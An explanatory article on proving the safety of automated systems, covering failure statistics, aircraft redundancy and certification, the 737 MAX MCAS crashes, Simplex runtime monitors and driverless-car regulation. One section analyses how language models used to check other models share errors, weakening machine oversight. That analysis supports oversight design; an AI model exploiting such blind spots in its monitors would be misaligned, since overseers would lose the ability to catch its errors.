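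This problem is worse for trading firms. An algorithm may send a million orders a day, but a single software fault or market panic can affect all of them, so it is better to count days than orders. Ten years of trading is about 2,500 days. If there is no catastrophic loss in that time, the rule of three gives an upper bound of one such loss every 833 trading days, or about one every three years and four months.

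Losses also vary in size, and the largest can outweigh everything else. A trading strategy might have a 999 in 1,000 chance of making $100,000 each day and a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing $200 million. It would lose about $100,000 a day on average, but it would have a 78% chance of getting through a year of 250 trading days without a loss. After such a year, its managers would probably conclude that the strategy was good.

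Trading days aren't independent, since turbulent days tend to cluster and other firms change their strategies. Statisticians can fit a curve to the worst losses on record and extend it to estimate larger ones, but the estimate depends on the shape of the curve where there are no data. A firm that limits the size of its positions enough to survive a bad estimate doesn't need to know as precisely how often catastrophic losses occur.

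### Using evidence from before the test

Bayesian methods combine test results with a prior, which is a probability based on earlier evidence. Suppose engineers have studied a car's design and think there is a 90% chance that it averages one fatal failure per billion miles and a 10% chance that it averages one per 100 million. If the car then drives 300 million miles without a fatal failure, the probability that it has the higher failure rate falls from 10% to 0.7% under Bayes' rule, because a car with that rate would have only a 5% chance of such a record, compared with 74% for a car with the lower rate.

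If the engineers had instead started at 50%, the same miles would leave a 6% chance that the car is bad. Getting down to 0.7% would take about 544 million miles. Starting at 90% therefore replaces about 244 million miles of driving, so the design study needs to justify that prior. A single fatal failure would multiply the odds that the car is bad by ten, raising the probability from 0.7% to about 7%.

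The calculation has another weakness, which more miles can't fix. It includes only two kinds of car, and gives no probability to one that drives perfectly until it meets a condition nobody has thought of. Some researchers therefore use conservative Bayesian methods, in which engineers state only a few beliefs they can defend, then assume the least favourable case consistent with them. This keeps the engineers from claiming more than they know, but they often need much more testing as a result.

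For driverless cars, some of the prior evidence is quite good. Waymo's cars don't drink or get tired, and Kalra and Paddock noted that alcohol was a factor in 41% of fatal crashes and distraction in 10%. Waymo also simulated fatal human crashes from Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who set off the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. But Waymo ran the simulation itself, and crashes caused by people can't include the kinds that only a machine would cause.

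### Does waiting for proof cost lives?

Waiting for more evidence also does harm if human drivers keep killing people in the meantime. Kalra and Groves argued this for RAND in 2017, using a model of 500 possible futures. In every one, introducing driverless cars early saved more lives over the long term than waiting until they were nearly perfect.

RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) compares two scenarios. In the first, driverless cars go on sale in 2020, when they are 10% safer than the average driver. They become about 90% safer by 2035 and account for 80% of American driving after 40 years. In the second, regulators keep driverless cars off the market until 2040, when the cars are nearly perfect, and they reach 80% of driving after 30 years. By 2070, the early policy has saved 1.1 million lives and the late one 580,000.

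The argument is correct that delay has victims, but its estimates depend on its assumptions. In *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* (2017), Kalra and Groves explain that users choose how fast the cars improve and spread, and the model doesn't predict either. Much of the difference between the two examples comes from the 20-year delay. Waymo has since reported 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers without selling any cars to the public. That figure doesn't measure deaths, but it suggests that cars may improve a great deal before they go on general sale, so a strict standard might not delay them by 20 years.

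Showing that a car is 10% safer is a harder problem. By the formula in RAND's 2016 study, a fleet would have to drive about 51 billion miles to have an 80% chance of showing a 10% reduction in deaths. A regulator who tried to approve cars as soon as they were 10% safer could easily approve some that were 10% worse. Kalra and Groves acknowledged that there was no accepted way to measure whether a car had reached a given level of safety. Kalra also warned that a public backlash after a crash could halt the industry and lead to the most deaths of all. She thought the right time to introduce the cars was probably somewhere between "just better than average" and nearly perfect. RAND disclosed that her husband had co-founded Nuro, a driverless-vehicle company, and said that this had no influence on the research.

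The early scenario has proved wrong as a forecast. Fox News reports that, according to NHTSA, nobody can yet buy a Level 4 car, although people can ride in one. The case for deploying automation early is much weaker for airliners, where fatal accidents are already so rare that a delay would cause few deaths.

Less is at stake when the deployment is small. If driverless cars did 1% of American driving, a death rate 10% above or below the 2016 rate would change the number of deaths by about 37 a year. Regulators could let the fleet grow as evidence comes in, which is close to Kalra and Paddock's recommendation of pilot studies and rules designed to change with the results. A small fleet also limits how many people a shared fault can hurt, if the company sends each update to a few cars before the rest.

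## Can another machine do the checking?

Another machine can do the checking if it has its own source of information, seldom fails in the same cases as the system it checks, and can start a safe fallback by itself. Airbus airliners have used such checks since the 1980s. A machine doesn't get bored, and it can react in a fraction of a second. But two machines that share a sensor, a specification or training data may make the same mistake, and then their agreement is no evidence that either is right.

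### Paired flight-control computers

On a fly-by-wire aircraft, the pilot's stick sends electrical signals to computers, which move the control surfaces on the wings and tail. A wrong signal could throw the aircraft out of control before a pilot understood what was happening. In *Airbus Fly-by-Wire*, Airbus employees Traverse, Lacaze and Souyris explain how the company guards against this.

Each flight-control computer has two channels, with separate processors, memories, power supplies and software. The command channel calculates how far to move a surface such as the elevator, which raises or lowers the nose, and sends the order. The monitoring channel checks that the command channel works correctly. If their results differ significantly, the channel that detects the difference cuts the computer's connection to the controls. Another computer, already running on standby, takes over almost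 instantly, and the pilots don't have to do anything.

The comparison can't show which channel is wrong, so the design disconnects both and depends on having a spare. The A340-600 has four computers that can each control pitch alone. Three would meet the safety target, but the fourth allows the aircraft to take off with one out of order.

Identical spares don't protect against a common-cause failure, in which several systems fail at once for the same reason. Airbus therefore uses two types of computer. On the A380 they have different processors and software, and the secondary type performs fewer functions. On one A320 flight, the air conditioning broke down and both computers of one type overheated and failed, because some computers of that type had a component that couldn't withstand the specified temperatures. On an A340, a fault in a single component temporarily disabled all three primary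 computers. Traverse and colleagues cite both cases as proof that the second type was worth having.

Even these differences take planning. Fewer companies make electronic components than before, so two design teams that choose parts separately will probably pick some of the same ones. Airbus now has the teams agree on different parts.

Huebener, Luckner and Weber (2024) note that engineers typically develop the control laws for both paired channels from a common set of requirements. If a requirement is wrong, both channels can follow it perfectly and agree. Two computers programmed with the DC-9's rule for suppressing wind-shear warnings would both have given no warning at Charlotte.

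### A simple controller that can take over

Two good driving programs may choose different paths around a parked van, so a disagreement between them doesn't mean either is wrong. The Simplex design, a form of runtime assurance, instead checks whether the chosen action is safe. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) describes its three parts: a complex controller that performs well but is hard to verify, a simpler controller that engineers can verify, and a decision module that switches between them.

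Engineers first work out which states are recoverable, meaning that the simple controller could take over and keep the system safe from then on. The decision module must switch to that controller before the system leaves those states. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) explains that the module also needs a margin because it checks only at intervals.

Suppose a car is travelling towards a stopped lorry at 20 metres per second (about 45 mph), and the simple controller can only brake. If the brakes slow the car by 8 metres per second every second, it needs 25 metres to stop (20² ÷ 16). The decision module checks the distance every tenth of a second, during which the car covers two metres, so it must switch to the simple controller at the first check that finds the lorry less than 27 metres away. Until then, the complex controller can drive without interference.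 Once the danger has passed, the module can hand control back to it.

The guarantee depends on the assumption about the brakes. If a wet road halves their effect, the car needs 50 metres to stop. If the decision module still doesn't brake until the lorry is 27 metres away, the car will hit it at about 14 metres per second, even though every part has worked as designed.

The F-16's automatic ground-collision avoidance follows the same pattern, according to *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021). Its simple controller is the fixed roll-and-pull manoeuvre. The paper also describes designs that calculate a safe path during operation and return to the latest one if a new command would leave no safe way out, so engineers don't need to verify a backup controller in advance. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues proved that such checks can keep a system safe in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture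 for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (2021), and applied them to groups of F-16s whose neural-network controllers sometimes gave unsafe commands.

The Simplex design protects only against faults in the complex controller. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the decision module and the simple controller must run correctly in every cycle. If all three share one computer and it freezes, they all stop and the protection is lost.

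### A separate collision checker in a car

Researchers have applied the Simplex design to cars. In *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022), the software calculates the entire area the car could reach in the near future. If that area overlaps an obstacle or the area another vehicle could reach, a controller designed to avoid collisions takes over.

Zoox's robotaxis have a related safeguard. The main system detects other road users, predicts their movements and plans a path. According to Zoox (2026), a separate layer uses its own perception and algorithms to judge whether the path is safe, and intervenes if it isn't. Zoox's job advertisement *Software Engineer* (2026) adds that this layer processes raw sensor data with both geometric calculations and deep learning. It can therefore detect a pedestrian the main software has missed. But it also relies on the vehicle's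 sensors, so a sensor fault could affect both systems.

Waymo's checker may be less independent. Its *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes a separate AI-based system that tests every planned path against physical limits and traffic laws, and blocks those that fail. The company calls this system independent but doesn't mention separate perception. If the checker relies on the driving system's list of nearby objects, it will approve a path through a pedestrian who is missing from the list. Waymo argues that cars run by a single neural network lack such a check, though Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) notes that this standard would also favour Waymo over newer rivals.

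The Uber car that killed Elaine Herzberg had a more independent checker, Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking, but Uber had switched it off. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* reports that Volvo's radar could have interfered with Uber's sensors. Fortune (2018) reports that Uber also wanted to avoid erratic driving. These were real engineering problems, since a checker that brakes for no reason can cause a crash. But The Daily Beast's *Uber Turned Off Braking System in Fatal 2018 Autonomous Driving Test* reports that investigators concluded Volvo's system would probably have prevented the death.

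### How one sensor brought down two airliners

The Boeing 737 MAX had two sensors measuring its angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, but its automated MCAS software used only one of them at a time. When the angle of attack was high, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to push the nose down. Boeing added the software because the aircraft's engines, which were larger than the previous model's and sat higher and farther forward, made the control column feel lighter near a stall than regulations allowed.

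Leeham News' *FAA recertifies Boeing 737 MAX* explains that the safety analysis had classed MCAS as non-hazardous, which made a single sensor acceptable. The analysis assumed that pilots would recognise an unwanted command and counter it quickly. But pilots didn't know MCAS existed, and the alert for disagreement between the two sensors worked only if the airline had bought an optional gauge.

Before Lion Air flight 610, mechanics fitted a replacement sensor that a repair shop in Florida had miscalibrated. Investigators could not establish that anyone had tested it properly after installation. The faulty sensor caused similar trouble on the aircraft's previous flight. That crew landed safely, but their defect report was incomplete and nobody fixed the fault, according to a summary of *Final Report B38M (PK-LQP) en route northeast of Jakarta Indonesia* (2019) by KNKT, Indonesia's accident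 investigators.

On 29 October 2018, the same sensor triggered MCAS after take-off from Jakarta. According to the FAA (2020), the American aviation regulator, the pilots could raise the nose with a switch on the control column, but releasing the switch reset MCAS, which pushed the nose down again five seconds later. Each command moved the stabiliser a further fixed amount, regardless of its position, until the pilots could no longer counter it with the elevator. The aircraft crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people aboard.

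Nine days later, the FAA ordered crews to follow a revised emergency procedure while Boeing worked on the software. This stopgap still relied on pilots to recognise the fault in time. On 10 March 2019, false readings from one sensor triggered MCAS on an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX, which crashed, killing all 157 people aboard. Regulators grounded the model within days.

The FAA then required that safe flight after any foreseeable stabiliser failure must not depend on how quickly the crew carried out an emergency procedure. Boeing made these changes before the FAA cleared the aircraft to fly again in November 2020:

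| Problem | Change |
|---|---|
| One false reading could trigger MCAS | MCAS uses both sensors and doesn't act on readings more than 5.5 degrees apart |
| MCAS repeated its command after the pilots corrected it | MCAS acts only once each time the angle becomes too high |
| Repeated commands could overpower the elevator | A limit leaves pilots enough elevator movement to control the aircraft |
| A rare computer fault could also move the stabiliser | The flight-control computers monitor each other and shut down wrong commands |
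| The sensor-disagreement alert needed an optional gauge | The alert works on every aircraft |

Boeing also revised or added eight emergency procedures, and the FAA required new pilot training. The most important change was that MCAS no longer acts when its sensors disagree. Two sensors are enough because pilots can fly safely without MCAS. A function the aircraft always needs would require a third source or a different backup. Comparing two sensors also won't reveal an error if both give the same wrong reading.

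### The chance that both fail

Suppose a system fails in a share p of cases and its checker fails in a share q. If their failures are independent, both fail in p × q of cases. More generally,

P(both fail) = p × q + Cov

Cov is the covariance, which measures how much the system and the checker tend to fail in the same cases. It is positive if the same cases are hard for both, and negative if the checker does best where the system does worst.

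The failure rates of the system and the checker can covary across cases even when neither machine influences the other. Suppose that in case x the system fails with probability a(x) and the checker independently fails with probability b(x). Both then fail with probability a(x) × b(x). Averaged over all cases, this equals the product of the two average failure rates plus the covariance between a and b.

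Suppose the system and its checker each fail once in 1,000 cases. If their failures were independent, both would fail in one case in a million. Now suppose that one case in 10,000 is hard, such as low sun on a wet road, and that each machine fails in half of these hard cases.

| Cases | Share of all cases | Failure rate of each machine | Joint failures per million cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.99% | 0.095% | 0.9 |
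| Hard | 0.01% | 50% | 25.0 |
| All | 100% | 0.1% | 25.9 |

The hard cases account for only 5% of each machine's failures but 97% of joint failures. They make joint failures about 26 times as common as they would be if the machines failed independently, although the correlation between the two machines' failures is only about 0.025. Halving both machines' failure rates in ordinary cases would barely help, leaving 25.2 joint failures per million.

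A much less accurate checker could do better. If a checker failed once in 100 cases, but no more often in hard cases than in easy ones, both machines would fail on the same case only 10 times per million. An engineer who compared the two checkers by their overall error rates would choose the wrong one.

### Programs that fail together

Some engineers hoped that if separate teams wrote the same program, the versions would fail independently and could be put to a vote. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested that assumption in 1984. Their paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, describes how students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The students worked separately, and each program had to pass 200 random tests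 before the researchers accepted it.

The researchers then ran every program on a million more tests and compared the results with those of a program they had already tested heavily. Of the students' 27 programs, 23 gave correct results more than 99.9% of the time, including six that never failed. But two or more programs failed on 1,255 of the tests, about ten times the 126 or so expected if the programs failed independently. On two tests, eight programs failed.

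In one pair, the two programs came from different universities. The first failed 323 times and the second 936 times. If their failures were independent, we would expect them to fail together about 0.3 times. They failed together 323 times, so the second program failed every time the first did.

Some programmers made the same subtle mistakes. Four compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, and rounding then produced wrong answers in borderline cases. Others forgot one of the two angles at which three points lie on a straight line. Knight and Leveson found no fault in the specification that would explain these errors.

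The programs were short and most of the students had little professional experience, so the factor of ten may not apply to flight software. Two programs that fail on the same test may also give different wrong answers, and comparing them would then reveal the problem. Knight and Leveson concluded only that engineers can't calculate the reliability of multiple versions by assuming they fail independently, not that multiple versions are useless. Whether to use them has become a practical question again because language models make extra versions cheap to write, as The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes.

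### Shared errors among language models

Language models may be more alike than the students were, since developers train them on much of the same text. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models were both wrong, they often gave the same answer. More accurate models shared more errors, so choosing a better model as the checker may also make the check less independent. Using a different company's model doesn't guarantee independence, since one Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to more than 99% of the questions that both got wrong.

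*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a test question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. When 15 models voted, the majority was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, even though at least one model was right on 98.4%. The inclusion of weaker models may partly explain the vote's lower accuracy. The 87% figure is more direct evidence of shared errors, though people taking the test might choose the same tempting options.

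*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) tries to allow for this. It counts how often each pair of models gives the same wrong answer, and compares that with how often they would do so by chance, estimated from other models' wrong answers to the same questions. A firm could use a similar comparison to choose a checker that differs from its main model.

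Forecasting is closer to the work of a trading agent. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. It cites 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for people. If the errors of three equally accurate forecasters have a correlation of 0.77, averaging their forecasts reduces the error variance by only about 15%, compared with 53% at a correlation of 0.2.

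These correlations probably overstate how much the models share mistakes, because a surprising event makes all sensible forecasters wrong in the same direction. The human figure comes from other research, which may have used easier or harder questions. Even so, a bank that had one language model approve another's trades would be unwise to multiply their error rates to estimate how often both would be wrong.

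### What a machine checker cannot recognise

A machine can best replace a human checker when engineers can define the danger in advance as something measurable, such as two sensors disagreeing or terrain ahead. The machine must also be able to act on what it detects. A sensor-disagreement alert leaves the pilots to work out what to do, while the revised MCAS stops operating when the sensors disagree. Likewise, a hard block on an oversized trading order works even if the trader ignores the warnings.

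Engineers can measure a checker's independence by feeding the main system false readings and counting how often the checker stops the resulting errors. They should also test the checker on the main system's real mistakes, because they can plant only the faults they think of.

No checker can recognise a danger that its designers left out and its training didn't cover. A collision checker may approve a taxi's path past a stopped school bus because the road is clear at that moment. Adding the traffic law helps only if the checker can also recognise the bus's flashing lights. The checker may also fail to detect that its fallback, stopping the taxi, has become dangerous because the taxi is blocking a fire engine. A person might understand these situations at once, but can help only if they can see what is happening and have time to act.

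Companies can find some missing rules by investigating every disagreement between the checker and the main system. To find cases where both made the same mistake, engineers need outside evidence, such as a complaint from a school district or a defect report from the previous flight.

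## What must be shown before an aircraft or a car may act without a human check?

Before an airliner carries passengers, its manufacturer must convince an aviation authority that the most harmful system failures are also the rarest. An American carmaker can put a driverless car on the road without first showing the federal regulator how well it drives. Britain and the United Nations have written rules for cars that are closer to aviation's because they require an authority to examine the evidence before the car enters service.

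### How rare must an aircraft failure be?

The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), which advises manufacturers on how to show that an airliner's systems are safe, classifies failure conditions by their effects. A failure condition is an outcome, such as the loss of all airspeed readings, regardless of which faults cause it. Regulators assign a rough number to each class, and engineers use the classes to decide how strictly to develop the software.

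| Severity | Typical effect | How often it may happen | Limit per flight hour | Software level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | Once or more in each aircraft's life | None this strict | D |
| Major | Much less margin for safety, possible injuries | Several times across many aircraft | 1 in 100,000 | C |
| Hazardous | Crew too overloaded to rely on, or a few people killed or badly hurt | A few times across all aircraft of the type | 1 in 10 million | B |
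| Catastrophic | Several deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | Never in the life of the type | 1 in a billion | A |

The limit of one in a billion applies to each catastrophic failure condition separately. Older European guidance, *AMJ 25.1309*, explains where the limit came from. Airliners were having about one serious accident per million flight hours, and system failures caused roughly a tenth of them, so regulators set a target of one in 10 million hours for all systems together. They then assumed that an airliner has about 100 catastrophic failure conditions and divided the target among them. The European text calls the number 100 arbitrary, according to Sassofia (2024), a training firm. EASA nevertheless plans to apply the limit to electric air taxis that carry passengers over crowded areas, the International Federation of Airworthiness reports.

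Suppose 1,000 aircraft of one type each fly 3,000 hours a year for 30 years, or 90 million hours in total. A failure condition at the limit would have about a 9% chance of occurring in that time. If all 100 failure conditions were at the limit, the fleet would have about nine crashes. Modern airliners do better, presumably because most of their failure conditions are well below the limit. The target leaves out crashes that pilots or weather cause without any system failing.

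Engineers reach such small numbers by calculating how often several failures would coincide. Suppose two channels can each move the elevator, and each fails once in 100,000 hours. If their failures are independent, both will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours, well within the limit. Now suppose one channel is a standby that is inspected every 1,000 hours, and nobody would notice its failure between inspections. It would be out of action about 0.5% of the time, and the aircraft would lose both channels about once in 20 million hours, 50 times more often than the limit allows. The manufacturer would need to add an alert for the standby's failure or require a test before each flight.

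No single failure on an aircraft may cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is. The FAA treats several failures as one if the manufacturer can't show that they are independent, so two sensors that could freeze in the same ice count as a single sensor. The manufacturer therefore can't multiply the sensors' small failure probabilities together when one cause could disable both.

The calculation depends on classifying each failure correctly, which Boeing did not do with MCAS. After the two 737 MAX crashes, Congress passed a law in 2020 requiring the FAA to have manufacturers document failure modes and pilots' response times more clearly. The 2024 guidance implements that requirement.

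### Software that nobody can test for long enough

Software fails when it meets a situation that its developers handled wrongly, not because it wears out, so engineers can't estimate its failure rate as they would a pump's, from thousands of similar units. Testing also can't establish that such failures happen less than once in a billion hours. Regulators instead require development assurance, a planned set of activities meant to find and correct mistakes in the requirements, the design and the code.

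For airborne software, manufacturers usually follow DO-178C, a standard that the American body RTCA published in 2011 with its European counterpart. Level D software must meet 26 objectives, and level A software must meet 71. For 30 of the level A objectives, someone other than the author must verify the work. Developers trace each system requirement to more detailed requirements, then to the code that implements them and the tests that check it. They also trace the code back to the requirements, so that they can explain or remove any code that has no matching requirement.

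Level A also has a strict rule about how thoroughly engineers must test the code. Suppose the autopilot should raise the nose only if landing mode is on and at least one of two height sensors works. These three conditions can combine in eight ways. Engineers need at least four tests. For each condition, the tests must include two that differ only in that condition and give different results. If a programmer wrote "both sensors" instead of "at least one", the code would fail two of those tests.

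These activities are good at showing that software meets its requirements, but much weaker at showing that the requirements are right. Even a perfect comparison of code with requirements would not have caught the DC-9's seven-second suppression of wind-shear warnings. No one has proved that level A development produces software that fails less than once in a billion hours, and DO-178C doesn't let engineers treat a level as a failure rate. Confidence in the process comes largely from decades of airline service in which coding errors have caused very few accidents.

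### Approving an automatic landing in fog

Automatic landing shows how these methods can justify removing a human check. In the thickest fog, which aviation rules call Category III, pilots may not see the runway until just before touchdown. Whether they need to see it at all depends on what the system does when part of it fails.

When a fail-passive system fails, it disconnects without upsetting the aircraft's path and leaves the pilots to fly. They must see enough of the runway by about 50 feet or go around. A fail-operational system can lose a channel and still complete the landing, so regulators can allow a landing in which the pilots never confirm by sight that the aircraft is over the runway. If a channel fails above the system's alert height, typically between 100 and 200 feet, the pilots go around, but if it fails below that height, the remaining channels continue the landing. For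 example, a channel that fails once in 10,000 hours has only about a one in 1.2 million chance of failing during the last 30 seconds, so the aircraft can rely on the remaining channels for that long.

The manufacturer must also show that the system lands accurately when nothing has failed. Under the American criteria for Category III, no more than one landing in a million may touch down less than 200 feet past the start of the runway. The same limit applies to landing with the outer wheels more than 70 feet from the centreline, which is five feet from the edge of a runway 150 feet wide. European rules add a limit of one in 100,000 when one condition, such as crosswind, stays at its worst permitted value.

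Test flights alone would need 3 million landings without a miss to show that at most one in a million misses, by the rule of three. Manufacturers instead simulate the landings, varying the wind, turbulence, aircraft weight, runway slope and errors in the radio beam. They then check the simulator's predictions against a few hundred real landings, which are too few to measure a one-in-a-million risk but can show whether the simulator gets ordinary landings wrong.

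The approval covers more than the aircraft. The airline must train its crews and maintain the equipment to a higher standard. The FAA's criteria also call for about 100 successful landings in normal service before an airline uses a new system in the lowest visibility. The airport must have suitable transmitters and keep vehicles and other aircraft away from their beams. In November 2011, a Singapore Airlines Boeing 777 landing automatically at Munich ran off the runway after a departing aircraft disturbed the beam guiding it. Nobody was hurt. Visibility was good enough that the airport wasn't protecting the beam as it would in fog, but the evidence for the landing system applied only to an undisturbed signal.

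### Why learned systems fit this method badly

Suppose a manufacturer wants a neural network to find the runway in camera images, so that aircraft can land automatically at airports that have no radio beams to guide them. "Find the runway" is a clear requirement, but engineers can't break it down into smaller requirements and trace each to a part of the network. The developers' choice of training images determines much of the network's behaviour. EASA (2026) describes this difficulty in a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, and adds that learned systems may be sensitive to changes in their surroundings or to updates.

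The usual test of code coverage also loses most of its value for neural networks. A network performs almost the same multiplications whatever the image shows, so processing a single image can run nearly every line of its code. The software could pass the strictest coverage rule and still fail to recognise a runway under snow.

EASA instead asks for evidence about the data and the learning process. The developer must define the conditions the system will face, show that the training data represent them, and test how well the network performs on new and altered examples. This is sensible, but rare events are again a problem. A test on 100,000 images with no misses supports, at most, a claim that the miss rate is below about 3 in 100,000, and only if the images are independent and resemble those the aircraft will meet. It may be easier to justify relying on a conventional monitor that can reject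 the network's answer than to show that the network is almost never wrong.

EASA sorts aviation AI into four levels. At Level 0, AI gathers or analyses information and has no part in decisions. At Level 1 it assists people, at Level 2 it acts under their oversight, and at Level 3 it may operate with little or no human intervention in real time. EASA published its first proposed rules on AI trustworthiness in November 2025. According to Bailey, in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation*, they concern assistance and cooperation between people and AI, which correspond to Levels 1 and 2. Unmanned Airspace reported that EASA planned a second proposal in 2026 to apply the general framework to each area of aviation. In June 2026 the agency published a draft of its updated technical guidance. An applicant who wants a Level 3 system in an airliner therefore has no settled European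 rule to follow.

The EASA paper states a principle for AI tools that aviation organisations use in their work. A tool may need no approval of its own if someone fully and independently verifies its output. If people rely on the output without that check, the tool needs evidence in proportion to the risk. EASA also warns that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough, and suggests that authorities ask whether the person can realistically perform that role when something goes wrong.

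The European Cockpit Association goes further and considers "black box" systems, whose decisions people can't understand or track, unsuitable, according to Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*. Taken literally, this view would exclude most neural networks, including some that a simple monitor could keep safe.

In its 2024 roadmap for AI safety, the FAA separates learned AI, which stays fixed after training, from learning AI, which keeps changing in service, and favours starting with lower-risk uses. The roadmap doesn't specify how much evidence would be enough to approve a system. A joint committee of SAE International and its European counterpart has worked since 2019 on a development standard for machine learning in aircraft. The FAA lets manufacturers propose other ways of meeting its system-safety rules, so an applicant can try to justify a learned system, but must first agree with the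 agency on what would count as proof.

### Self-certification of American cars

American carmakers certify that their vehicles meet the federal safety standards. NHTSA, the road-safety regulator, may check afterwards and can seek a recall if it finds a violation or a dangerous defect. In Europe, a new model needs approval before it can carry passengers (Stanciuc, 2026, *US safety regulator says it is evaluating Tesla's Cybercab rollout*).

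The federal standards mostly concern equipment, such as brakes, lights and mirrors. None requires a test of whether a car can turn left across traffic or recognise a school bus. Some states have rules that partly cover this omission. California, for example, requires permits before a company may test or operate cars without a driver. In states without such rules, regulators may not examine how a company's car drives until something goes wrong.

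Recalls can work faster for driverless cars than for ordinary ones, because a company can send new software to its whole fleet. But somebody has to discover the fault on public roads first. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reports that Waymo recalled thousands of cars and suspended freeway driving after its taxis drove through construction zones at speed. A recall also may not fix the fault. Waymo's taxis continued to pass stopped school buses after the company installed its fix.

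In July 2026, NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, announced a plan to set standards for how driverless cars drive. The agency will first ask the public and the industry which "behavioral competencies" a driverless car needs and how to test them. It aims to finish before President Trump's term ends in January 2029. Morrison wants standards objective enough that a manufacturer can know "with certainty" whether its car passes.

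Objective tests would be clearly better than none, and federal law requires safety standards to use objective terms. But developers can prepare for the tests. A car that stops for the test bus on a clear afternoon may not stop for a bus half hidden by a lorry in the rain. NHTSA could vary the scenes and keep some secret, but manufacturers would then be less certain of passing. No practical set of tests would show that fatal errors are rare enough.

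### The Cybercab audit

Tesla's Cybercab, which has no permanently attached steering wheel, pedals or mirrors, has exposed a different problem with self-certification. Tesla certified that the car met every applicable federal standard and began carrying passengers in Austin on 3 September 2026. NHTSA opened an audit the same day. The audit covers an estimated 1,000 vehicles and examines how far Tesla relied on its own decision that some standards didn't apply to the car (NHTSA, *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification*, 2026).

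A week later, NHTSA sent Tesla 21 requests for information, which the company must answer under oath. The hardest request concerns a standard that requires "a foot control" for the brakes. NHTSA also asked whether Tesla had fitted temporary controls to certify the car and then removed them, which might break a rule against disabling required safety equipment. False or incomplete answers could bring penalties of up to $139 million, according to Primary Ignition's *Tesla Cybercab NHTSA Probe Escalates to Sworn Affidavit Demand* (2026).

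Tesla asked for eight more weeks to respond to NHTSA about the Cybercab's safety, and the agency gave it until 30 October. Tesla answered by then but marked its whole response confidential (Rivers, 2026, *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards*). NHTSA's chief counsel reviews confidentiality claims and can require a public version. As of early November, the agency had not found that the car violated any standard (UA.News, *Tesla asked to classify its response to NHTSA on Cybercab safety*).

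Amazon's Zoox also built a taxi without a steering wheel, but it applied for an exemption from the standards in August 2025, arguing that the car was at least as safe overall as one that met them. The exemption, granted in July 2026, allows up to 2,500 vehicles a year, according to Protos' *Tesla drops 6% as Cybercab faces federal audit*. Tesla did not seek an exemption, so it avoided the wait and the limit.

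Michael Brooks of the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, sees no reasonable reading of the standards that the Cybercab could meet. Philip Koopman, an engineer who studies driverless cars, expects that regulators could take years to resolve a creative interpretation of the standards while the cars stay on the road (International Business Times Australia's *NHTSA Opens Safety Audit Of Tesla's Cybercab Robotaxi*). Tesla's best argument is practical, since nobody aboard could use a brake pedal, and NHTSA proposed in June to drop the pedal requirement for driverless cars. But the existing standards remain in force until the agency finishes that work (Xinhua's *U.S. regulator opens probe into Tesla Cybercab self-certification*, 2026).

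Neither outcome would show how well a Cybercab drives, which is the more important question. Adding a brake pedal would satisfy the standard without improving the car's driving, and the car might still drive badly if the law required no pedal.

### A human monitor in every car

Congress has not passed a national law on driverless cars, and some cities are trying to set their own conditions. Cities can't set manufacturing standards, but they can try to control how companies use the streets. According to the Colombian magazine Semana, Minneapolis is considering an ordinance that would require a paid human monitor in every automated car, which would in practice ban driverless cars. Robin Wonsley, a council member, argues that residents and workers would otherwise have no protection if the companies arrived.

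Whether a monitor would prevent crashes depends on how often the car makes mistakes. At Waymo's reported rate, someone who rides 40,000 miles a year would be in an injury crash about once every 37 years, and many of those crashes would be another driver's fault. The monitor's job would be about as dull as that of the operator in Uber's fatal crash. In a new or less reliable car, the monitor would have more errors to catch.

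A person aboard could be more useful when there is time to act, for example by moving a stopped taxi out of a fire engine's way. Firefighters in Austin have asked for rapid towing arrangements and a direct line to the companies' human operators, which would cost less. Similar rules might give Minneapolis much of the safety benefit of having a person aboard, but not the jobs.

### Approval in Britain and under the United Nations rules

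Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a vehicle travels autonomously if its equipment controls it and nobody is monitoring the vehicle or its surroundings in order to intervene immediately. To be authorised, the vehicle must be able to do this "safely and legally", which means to an acceptably safe standard and with an acceptably low risk of breaking traffic law. Even a driver-assistance system that rarely crashes can't be authorised if it needs someone to watch the road.

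The Act requires the government to set out safety principles for applying the test. The principles must aim for authorised vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and to make roads safer overall. The government planned to have the full scheme in force in the second half of 2027.

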